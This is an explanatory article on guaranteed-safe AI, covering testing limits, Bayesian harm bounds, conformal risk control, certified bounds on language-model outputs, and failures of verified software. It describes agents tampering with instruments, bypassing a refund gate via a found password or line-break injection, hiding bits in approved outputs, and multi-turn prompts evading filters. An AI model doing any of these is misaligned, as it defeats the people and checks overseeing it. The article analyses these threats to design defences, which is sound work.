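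They also examined whether testers could confirm the target faster by fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written versions doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently, and testers would need equally long trials to confirm that.

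Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered a tester who starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the tester should put the probability of surviving another s hours at t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of surviving another year. For a 99.99 per cent chance, it would need to have run for about 10,000 years without failing.

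This calculation assumes that the tester knows nothing except the test results, but other evidence can support a much lower risk. Suppose engineers have a proof about an action gate and are 99 per cent confident that the proof's assumptions hold. If they hold, the gate never fails; otherwise it fails at some unknown rate p. A high p would have shown up in the tests, and a very low p adds little risk, so after n clean tests the worst case is p ≈ 1/n. The probability of failure on the next action is then at most about 0.01/(2.7 × n). A million clean tests would support a risk of about 4 in a billion per action, compared with about one in a million from tests alone. Researchers are still developing this kind of reasoning, for example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). The method suits gates better than language models,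 since nobody has good grounds to be 99 per cent confident that a language model never fails.

Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently, which matters for AI agents. A flight controller may read its sensors ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the same target after about 1.3 years of testing. They cautioned that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone has to check whether each answer is right.

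The refund agent is slow in this sense, because it handles only about 100 requests a day. If a simulated request takes five seconds and the retailer runs 100 copies at once, 3 million requests take less than two days and support a rate below one in a million. Making the simulated customers realistic and recognising wrong refunds are the hard parts.

### Dividing a yearly limit among many actions

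A failure rate of one in a million per action is impressive for an agent that acts 100 times a day, but if failures are independent, an agent that acts a million times a year has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure each year.

Operators can work backwards from the yearly risk they will accept to a limit on the risk of each action. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, and the probability of a serious accident must stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related, so it is enough to keep the risk of each action below 1 in 10 billion. By the rule of three, supporting that limit through testing would take 30 billion actions without a serious accident, or 30,000 years of the agent's work.

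The operator can divide the risk limit unequally among actions. Most actions, such as looking up an order, may carry almost no risk, which leaves more of the limit for the few riskier ones. But this requires an estimate of the risk of each action, and testing gives only an average.

### Bounding harm with cautious theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose bounding the probability of harm from each action when an AI suggests it. A guardrail would then refuse any action whose bound is too high.

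The method starts with a list of theories about how the world works, one of which is true. Each theory has a prior probability, its plausibility before any data arrive, and predicts both the data and the chance that a given action causes harm. By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior probability, its plausibility after the data, is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. The most pessimistic theory on the list always gives a safe upper bound on the chance of harm, but it may predict disaster from every action. The method therefore needs to discard far-fetched theories without discarding the true one.

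If the observations are independent and come from the same source, each new one raises, on average, the plausibility of the true theory relative to any rival that makes different predictions. After enough data, the true theory therefore has the highest posterior. The guardrail uses the theory that maximises posterior × predicted harm, called the cautious theory. This product is at least as large for the cautious theory as for the true theory. Since the cautious theory's posterior is no larger than the true theory's, its predicted harm must be at least as large. The probability of harm it predicts is therefore an upper bound on the true probability. The theorem guarantees that this bound holds from some point onwards, but it gives no way to tell when that point has been reached.

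An agent's actions influence what it sees next, so its observations are not independent, and the true theory may never become the most probable one. Bengio and colleagues show that its posterior is still unlikely to fall far below its prior. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Each observation multiplies W by the average probability that all the theories, weighted by plausibility, gave to that observation, and divides it by the probability that the true theory gave. Averaged over observations drawn from the true theory, this ratio is at most 1, so W doesn't grow on average. A nonnegative quantity that doesn't grow on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

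The guardrail can use this to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm prediction from any theory on the list is then an upper bound on the true theory's prediction.

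Suppose three theories remain. Theory A has a posterior of 70 per cent and predicts a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, B has 25 per cent and predicts 1 per cent, and C has 5 per cent and predicts 40 per cent. The average chance of harm, weighted by posterior, is about 2.3 per cent. If the true theory's prior was one in five and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.01. All three theories then stay on the list, and the guardrail has to use C's 40 per cent as the chance of harm.

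Without the assumption of independent data, the bound can fail with probability δ and is often much higher than the real risk. It also depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. However, it holds from the first observation onwards and covers all times at once, so δ counts only once, even in a long deployment. If the guardrail permits N actions, each with a bound of at most C, the total probability of harm is at most δ + N × C. To meet a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, δ therefore has to be below 1 in 10,000. With a million equally plausible theories at the start, α would have to be below 1 in 10 billion, and the guardrail would have to include some very implausible theories when calculating the bound.

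Both versions of the theorem require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. If the true theory is missing, independent data will at best lead to the theories closest to it, and their harm predictions may be too low.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent earns more by choosing arms with high payouts, but if a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes, which kills the agent and ends the game. With α close to zero, the guardrail refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it refused very few actions, and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The test starts with 1,024 equally plausible theories, so a guarantee with δ at 5 per cent needs α below 0.00005, where the guardrail is over-cautious.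 Even a guardrail that knew the true theory let many agents die when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per action, since taking that risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

The bound may also help against an agent that tampers with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the instruments record it. Both fit the data equally well until someone interferes with the instruments, so both stay on the list if α is small enough. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt to tamper.

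No one can yet carry out these calculations for a system that deals with the real world, where the list of theories would be astronomically long. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate the posteriors and to find the cautious theory. The agent might then learn to exploit the networks' errors, a problem the researchers list as open.

### Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It aims to build a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability of events, including harm, without goals of its own. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate product would be a guardrail for existing models.

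A learned estimator creates a new risk, because one with hidden goals could rate a dangerous action as safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, addresses this risk. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write without adopting their aims. Training would also reward the predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens after people act on its predictions. The paper calls the resulting property consequence invariance, which roughly means that rearranging the consequences of the predictions, with everything else equal, leaves the predictions unchanged. A predictor that always gives the same answer also has this property, so accuracy has to come from the rest of the training.

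The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, and the argument is that nothing in the training selects for that combination. If harm needed ten wrong answers, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, the chance of all ten being wrong would be 1 in 10 billion. But errors with a common cause, such as a gap in the training data, can occur together without any hidden goal.

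LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Excluding honest mistakes is a serious restriction for a limit of 1 in 10 billion per action, since a guardrail that errs once in a thousand dangerous cases is already very good. LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Its other published work includes a study of whether open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect disturbances to their internal activity. This work is still some way from producing a guardrail with a measured error rate.

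### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control needs only labelled examples, with no theory of how the world works. A retailer could use it to set a filter that scores the refund agent's draft emails for risk and holds back any that score above a threshold. Staff label 999 past drafts as acceptable or misleading, and count how many misleading ones each threshold would have let through. To keep the risk at or below 1 per cent, the retailer picks the loosest threshold that would have let through at most 9 misleading drafts.

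If the drafts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the probability that the next draft is misleading and gets through is guaranteed to be at most 1 per cent. The proof uses the loosest threshold that lets through at most 10 misleading drafts among the 999 old drafts and the new one. This threshold doesn't depend on which draft is new, so the new draft is one of the misleading drafts it lets through with a probability of at most 10/1,000. The retailer's threshold is at least as strict, because it lets through at most 9 misleading old drafts, and so at most 10 misleading drafts in total.

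With n labelled examples, the method can't certify a risk below 1/(n + 1) unless the filter holds back everything. Certifying a risk of one in 10 billion would take about 10 billion labelled examples, so conformal methods have the same limitation as testing.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, but it fails once customers change their stories to win refunds. A clean test record stops being representative for the same reason. The same model can also have different failure rates for different people (*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, 2026). Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average. If one customer in 50 is a fraudster and half of the replies to fraudsters are misleading, the overall rate can still be 1 per cent, even though the filter fails badly in the cases that matter most.

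*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal methods to a guardrail that checks a language model's claims as it writes. It computes an upper limit, valid at a chosen confidence level, on the rate of unsafe text, and it can certify a set of guardrail settings. A tester who checks 20 unsafe settings at 95 per cent confidence should expect to approve one by luck, so *C-SafeGen* divides the permitted chance of error among the settings.

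### Certified bounds on language-model outputs

Several groups have published certified bounds for real language models. Each bound applies to a stated distribution of inputs, and most show how unsafe a model is.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes sound bounds on the chance that a language model's reply to a single prompt is acceptable. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so each complete reply has a probability. BEAVER explores the replies in order of likelihood and checks each one automatically. If it has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 60 per cent and bad ones with 10 per cent, the chance of an acceptable reply lies between 60 and 90 per cent. Exploring the remaining 30 per cent narrows the range.

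Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each task used 300 prompts, most of them written to provoke bad behaviour, and limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens. They call a prompt risky if the probability of a bad reply is above 10 per cent. For toxic text, BEAVER proved 281 of the 300 prompts risky for Google's Gemma-3-12B, whereas random sampling of replies with the same computing budget proved only 52. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER found 54 risky prompts and 142 safe ones, and left 104 undecided.

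A "safe" verdict here means only that at least 90 per cent of the probability belongs to acceptable replies. The bounds also stay wide: for Qwen3-4B and toxic text, the average range was 68 to 91 per cent. Each unexplored reply is rare, but there are so many that their combined probability matters. Longer replies make this worse, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length.

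Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample so that they can generalise to other prompts. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of adversarial prompts for email addresses are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27 per cent. They also found that reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for checking its answer. In two reasoning models, 22 and 49 per cent of the reasoning texts that drafted secure code led to final answers that BEAVER certified as risky.

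*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions of prompts. One program generates simulated road scenes and asks a model that reads images whether a right turn is possible, which it always is. With 200 scenes per test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 78 to 88 per cent at noon in clear weather and 3 to 10 per cent in heavy rain. *Lumos* presents this as a critical safety failure, but a car that refuses a safe turn is mostly a nuisance. A more alarming result is that Llava, when asked in clear weather whether the car needed to stop, was right only 19 to 30 per cent of the time, and in one case said the road was clear when there was a barrier straight ahead.

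Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER to test ten distributions of adversarial prompts designed to extract email addresses, with 50 prompts from each. They estimated that Qwen-3 (4B) leaks an address with an average probability of at least 24 per cent. When they drew one reply per prompt with the model's default settings, the model appeared to keep the address private 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The default settings make likely words even more likely, while BEAVER covers everything the model could write at its raw probabilities. A bound therefore applies only to the prompts and sampling method it was computed for.

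*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) studies whole conversations. Its method, C3LLM, links related questions about a dangerous subject into a network and draws random conversations from it. GPT-4o judges whether any reply gives real help with the harmful goal, so the bounds are on how often GPT-4o finds such help. Each test used 50 conversations. On cybercrime, when the questions were random and some carried text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the typical 95 per cent interval was 72 to 94 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 to 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 20 to 47 per cent when the conversations steered towards the harmful goal.

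The best typical result, for Amazon's Nova Premier, was an interval of 0 to 7 per cent, which is what 50 conversations without a failure give. (The rule of three gives 6 per cent, and the interval is slightly wider because it allows for error on both sides.) So with 50 conversations, C3LLM can identify a very unsafe model, but can't show that any model's failure rate is below about 7 per cent.

Risk also accumulates over a conversation. If a model is safe on each turn with a probability of at least 99 per cent, whatever came before, the probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is only guaranteed to be at least 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter bounds by grouping similar conversation states. Filters that check one message at a time may not even guarantee 99 per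 cent safety on each turn. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every message scores below the risk threshold while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe.

### The range each method can reach

| Method | Lowest risk it can support | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests | About 3/n: 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 trials, 1 in a million from 3 million | Realistic trials whose results someone can judge |
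| A million clean tests plus 99 per cent confidence in a proof | About 4 in a billion | Grounds for the 99 per cent |
| Conformal risk control | 1/(n + 1): 1 per cent needs at least 99 labelled examples | Labelled examples that resemble future use |
| C3LLM | About 7 per cent from 50 conversations | The number of conversations |
| BEAVER | 10 per cent per prompt in the published tests | Unexplored replies, which multiply with length |
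| Bayesian harm bound | No lower limit in theory; tested only on a simulated gambling machine | The true theory's prior, and the computation |

No method that applies directly to a language model comes close to supporting a risk as low as 1 in 10 billion per action. An operator can get nearer by combining these methods with a proof about the software around the model. For the agent with a million actions a year and a yearly risk limit of 1 in 10,000, if a proved gate leaves only 1,000 actions able to cause a serious accident, each may carry a risk of 1 in 10 million. If a separate check stops 99 out of 100 dangerous actions, the agent itself may propose one in every 100,000 attempts. Supporting the agent's figure takes about 300,000 clean trials, and supporting the check's takes about 300 dangerous actions with none missed. Both tests are feasible, but the combined figure holds only if the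 check doesn't tend to fail on the same cases as the agent.

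## What assumptions do the guarantees need, and do they hold?

A proof or a risk bound holds only under its assumptions, and the mathematics can't confirm that they are true. The refund agent's daily cap, for example, is a theorem about a program. It limits the retailer's losses only if the bank, the network and the rest of the computer system behave as the proof requires. Most guarantees for AI systems depend on five assumptions:

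- The world model covers everything that matters to the claim.
- The specification captures what people meant.
- Every effect the AI can have passes through the gate.
- The trusted base, including the verifier and any code without a proof, is sound.
- Conditions in use match the conditions that the proof or the test assumed.

The refund gate hardly needs a world model, whereas a certificate for the water plant's controller depends heavily on all five assumptions.

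### Where verified software has failed

Some of the best evidence about which assumptions break comes from software that already had machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep the servers in agreement are notoriously easy to get wrong.

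The team found 16 bugs by reading the code, running tests and checking whether a bug in one system also existed in the others. None was in a protocol, although the team spent more than eight months looking and searched specifically for protocol bugs. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Examples of the consequences |
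|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk | 11 | Crashed servers, lost data, one command turning into several |
| Specification | 2 | A faulty program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | In one case, every program passed |

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. A bug in proved code survives only if the developers also make a mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides it, whereas a single mistake is enough in unproved code. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what had to be trusted for the proofs to hold.

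Three research prototypes are a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, but the verified C compiler CompCert shows a similar pattern. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), users have found far fewer bugs in CompCert than in ordinary compilers. Most of the CompCert bugs were in its last stage, which prints the machine instructions and has no proof. Proofs seem to work where they apply, so the assumptions are the best place to look for the remaining errors.

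### An incomplete world model

If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps guarantees its conclusion only with probability (1 − ε)^n, by the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues. With ε at 1 in 10,000, that probability falls to about 37 per cent after 10,000 steps, which a controller that acts once a second takes in less than three hours. The formula multiplies the probabilities that the model is right at each step, so ε must bound the probability that the model is wrong at a step, given that it was right at every earlier step.

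The condition "given that it has been right up to then" is easy to overlook. Suppose the model leaves out a valve that sticks exactly once in every 10,000 cycles, at an unpredictable moment. The chance that it sticks in any one cycle is 1 in 10,000, but it sticks in every run of 10,000 cycles, so the proof gives no guarantee for the whole run.

In other cases the formula is too pessimistic, because it counts every error in the model as an accident. If only one error in 20 leads to an accident, and the system otherwise returns to a state the proof covers, the figure rises from 37 to about 95 per cent.

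The formula suits occasional surprises, such as a power cut, better than permanent gaps in the model. If the engineers have forgotten a chemical reaction, the model may be wrong from the first step. A 1 per cent chance of such a gap lowers the supported probability by about one percentage point, however long the run, so shortening the run reduces only the risk from occasional surprises.

No proof can supply ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with reality. By the rule of three, supporting an ε of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 steps without a mismatch. To support 99 per cent safety over 10,000 steps, ε has to be about 1 in a million, which takes 3 million steps. The world model therefore needs the long testing that the proof was supposed to avoid. But because these tests are about the plant rather than a particular AI, operators can reuse the results when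 they replace the controller, provided that the new one doesn't take the plant into conditions that the tests never reached.

A monitor can keep making this comparison during operation, but only for quantities that somebody measures. A pressure sensor would reveal a leak but not contamination of the water.

### A specification that permits too much

IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and clients usually resend a request that gets no answer, so a server needs to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's servers did, but the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood it, the property they had proved didn't include this requirement. They then added a comment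 to the code saying so.

Both readings were reasonable, and most users would probably have assumed the stronger one. A refund gate with the same gap could pay one customer's $40 refund twice without exceeding its daily cap.

Chapar had a simpler specification error. A test program was meant to confirm that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. The program checked the post again instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

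Developers can look for such errors by breaking the program on purpose. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and runs the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification doesn't cover what the disabled code did. On three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to expose the gap about duplicates. Developers can also prove properties of the specification itself. The team combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request to add one could leave the counter at any value, which shows that the specification was missing something.

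A tool that removes code can't expose a requirement that is missing from both the code and the specification. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using narrow AI systems to generate surprising consequences of a draft specification. For instance, an AI could describe the worst day that the refund agent's rules allow. People often find it easier to recognise a bad outcome than to write a rule against it. Ammann also points out that a specification doesn't have to describe everything people value. It can list states that the system must not enter, or require only that a backup can always recover control.

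### Effects that bypass the gate

A proof about a gate covers only the effects that pass through it. An agent that finds a bank password in an old file may be able to bypass the gate. The gate and the system behind it can also interpret the same message differently. Verdi's client software separated commands with line breaks but didn't check for line breaks inside the data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first and the server would carry out both.

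A refund gate could have the same weakness if it sends approved payments to the bank as a text file with one payment per line and the agent supplies the customer's name. If the name contains a line break followed by another account number and amount, the gate checks one payment of $20 but the bank makes two payments.

The retailer can detect this by comparing the bank's statement with the gate's record every day, since a payment that bypassed the gate will appear only on the statement, but by then the money has gone. It is safer to pay refunds from a separate account that has no overdraft and receives $2,000 each morning, because the bank then enforces the cap even if the agent finds a way around the gate.

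A very capable AI might also use approved outputs to send hidden messages. If 1,024 delivery schedules all satisfy the specification, the verifier will approve any of them, and the AI's choice can send 10 bits to an accomplice. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This is possible for some tasks, such as finding the cheapest schedule with a fixed rule for breaking ties. It can't work for an email to a customer, because thousands of different emails would be acceptable. A looser version would limit how many bits the choice can carry.

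### Faults in the trusted base

The verifier is part of the trusted base, so a fault there can undermine every proof that depends on it. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's report only as far as the line with the number of errors. If the underlying prover crashed, the tool missed the later line reporting the crash and treated the program as verified, even if the program contained a false claim. The prover in IronFleet's own package came with incompatible libraries and crashed when it started.

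Developers can catch this kind of fault with little effort by regularly giving the verifier a false statement and checking that it rejects it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend running such checks on the machines that build the final program. All the serious faults they found were in the surrounding tools and error handling, not in the parts that reason about proofs. A regulator who checks a proof certificate independently doesn't depend on these tools.

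Bugs in the unproved code around a proof can be just as damaging. After a crash, a Verdi server tried to open its last saved state. If this failed for a temporary reason, such as too many open files, the server carried on as though no saved state existed and the earlier requests had never happened. A refund gate with this bug could pay $2,000 in the morning, crash at noon, restart with a total of zero and pay another $2,000. The proof about the running total would still be correct, but it assumes that the starting total matches what the gate has already approved, which would be false after the restart.

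To find such bugs, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and produces false error reports. This tool and their other tests can together detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers can also shrink the trusted base by proving more of it. *Igloo* (2020), which describes a method for verifying distributed systems, notes that a verified operating system can remove one assumption, but the description of the attacker will always be an assumption.

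### When a hard problem becomes easier

Cryptographic code also depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Suppose the refund gate accepts a new daily limit only if a manager has signed it digitally. Engineers can prove that the code checks signatures exactly as the published standard requires, but someone who could solve the underlying problem might still forge a signature. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard enough for any standard signature scheme, and a general proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Cryptographers trust a scheme because many capable people have tried to break it and failed.

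In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had each found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security partly relies on, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone found them. They don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that US security agencies see no immediate, widespread threat either. Both companies will now move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

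The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any verified programs depend on the affected mathematics, or which ones. If the gate's signature scheme depended on that mathematics, the proof about the gate's code would remain valid, but the gate would raise its limit for anyone who could forge the manager's signature. The gate's safety would depend on the signature scheme even if the proof covered the machine instructions, as AlphaProof Code's does.

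Such a failure is also very hard to notice in operation, because a good forgery looks exactly like a genuine signature. Warning has to come from researchers who try to break the scheme, and AI is speeding up their work. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. AI progress that makes proofs easier to produce can therefore also weaken an assumption that some of those proofs depend on.

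Operators can prepare by recording which guarantees depend on which scheme and making each scheme easy to replace. But replacing a scheme can't protect information that someone has already copied. The US National Security Agency, quoted by Arab News, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

### Conditions that no longer match

A guarantee can also fail because people use the system in ways its designers didn't plan for. In Verdi, a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests could crash the leading server when it tried to catch up, and could then crash the other servers one after another. The fault was in a function that a tool had generated from a verified program. The function was logically correct, but it needed more memory than the computer had set aside for it, and the proof didn't cover memory. Tests with a few thousand requests would not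 have shown the problem.

Load and memory are easy to measure, but changes in people's behaviour are much harder to monitor, such as customers learning which stories get refunds. The retailer can track how often each type of story appears and stop using the old figures when the pattern changes, but fraudsters who copy the most common honest story may barely change the pattern.

The guarantee also assumes that the system in use is the one the proof describes. Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics of guaranteed-safe AI, pointed out in 2024 that nobody can easily confirm that a particular machine's circuits match those in its proof, or that it has no hidden back door. Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a specified system, and that special hardware could show whether someone has tampered with the system. This is a sensible answer, but it makes the guarantee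 depend on cryptography, so a weakness in the signature scheme could affect every certificate that uses it.

### Physical and biological models

Dickson's broader objection is that success with software is weak evidence of what we can prove about the physical world. Proofs about software are possible because it is a system of symbols with exact rules. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof about the landing itself, or even that a short circuit wouldn't make the software fail. On this view, guarantees about the world will only ever concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it.

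Dickson's argument is strongest for the dangers that people most want to rule out. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level, starting from detailed measurements of its state. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point. They say that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed.

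Ammann replies that the model only has to over-approximate. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether it reaches 20 or 49. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about the starting state, because it can allow for every state consistent with the measurements.

For viruses, Ammann proposes asking only whether the virus could enter human cells, a much narrower question than whether a person would fall ill. Scientists would pair each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus couldn't infect anyone. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 cell-surface proteins, there would be 150,000 pairs to check, a large but finite task. Ammann accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

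This example shows how a cautious model can replace an impossible one, but it has gaps. Some viruses enter cells using several proteins that work together, so checking single pairs could miss them. A DNA sequence could also do harm without any virus, for example by allowing a common bacterium to produce a toxin. And the calculation for each pair would have to never underestimate the danger. Ammann calls the wider plan, which includes antibodies and monitoring, too hard for current capabilities. A DNA synthesiser that refuses to make anything on a fixed list of known pathogens is far more realistic, but its guarantee would cover only that list.

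The two sides disagree less about physical systems than their language suggests. Dickson would find it much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates. Ammann rejects the choice between certainty and a mere estimate, since a proof can also establish that a failure has at most a 1 per cent chance. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade, without having to describe steel perfectly. However, a terrorist or a hostile AI might search for a load that the engineers forgot, and an estimate based on ordinary use is weak evidence of safety against such an opponent.

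### Does every safety method need a world model?

Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues answer Dickson more generally, arguing that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A company that relies on testing also makes assumptions about how customers will behave, even if nobody has written them down. Once an assumption is written down, an outside expert can challenge it and a monitor can compare it with events.

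This answers the charge that guaranteed-safe AI is uniquely dependent on assumptions. But writing assumptions down helps only if someone checks them, and a model of a city's water supply might contain thousands. Dalrymple and colleagues also go further than they need to when they suggest that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no method can ensure it. People also make systems safer by starting small, watching what goes wrong and correcting it, often without an accurate model. That process doesn't produce a guarantee, and it can't be used where the first mistake would be a catastrophe.

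They also make an argument specific to AI. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI reliably carries out complicated plans. It would need a good model of the world to do this, so such a model must be possible. This argument is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a defender's model has to cover every plan that might work. The AI's own model could also be a network that nobody can read.

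### The cost of provable tasks

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests software against stated properties. He supports formal verification as one of several safety methods but thinks some researchers promise too much. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that dividing the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier doesn't solve it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He says proving that DNA is safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

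Moving the problem from understanding the AI to modelling the world can make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, it may be easier to describe a power grid than to understand the neural network that runs it. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by field. The world model is clearly simpler than the network for a payment system, but nobody has shown that this is true for a conversation with a customer.

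Hatfield-Dodds's economic objection is harder to answer. He expects that ordinary software, which can be proved correct, will not match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best. He would happily use provable software wherever it performs as well, but the remaining tasks will still need AI without a proof, with the risks that brings. Restricting AI to the role of a tool is also unstable, because a few lines of code can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and passing the answer to a robot. A company that keeps to provable tasks may therefore lose business to one that doesn't, while the danger remains.

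Ammann accepts part of this. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She also thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. She would use it for electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, where the science is good enough. Each application would be narrow, but the same method could produce many of them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a developer could reuse specifications and verification tools, so each new system would cost less to verify than the last.

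Her best reply to the point about instability is that some benefits don't require every developer to cooperate. Verified software in power stations and water systems would make them harder to attack, even for an AI built by someone else without any guarantee. This would reduce the harm such an AI could do, though it wouldn't make the AI itself safer.

She wants guaranteed-safe AI to handle systems so capable that direct contact may be unsafe, because they could model and exploit human psychology. Yet she also says that individual human behaviour is a poor fit for the method. The consistent solution is to keep such systems away from open conversation and accept only outputs that a verifier can check. That may be wise, but it excludes a large share of what people pay AI to do, which is the drawback Hatfield-Dodds has in mind. How large a drawback this is remains unknown, because ARIA cancelled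 the grant that would have tested the approach in one physical setting.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

The objection that formal verification takes too much labour largely no longer applies to ordinary software. In her reply, Ammann conceded that formally verified systems were simpler than the ones she hoped for and took a great deal of work. She expected AI to change this, and cited a mathematics benchmark on which the success rate had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. The verification of Signal's code by AI agents shows that she was right about proofs.

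Proofs that take less work also help with the trusted base. Five of the 11 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the connecting code involved communication between computers, and three involved the disk. It is now practical for developers to prove much more of this code. But easier proofs haven't made the largest neural networks verifiable, because their size and rounded arithmetic cause separate problems. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that model weights are intractable therefore still holds for the models that companies sell.

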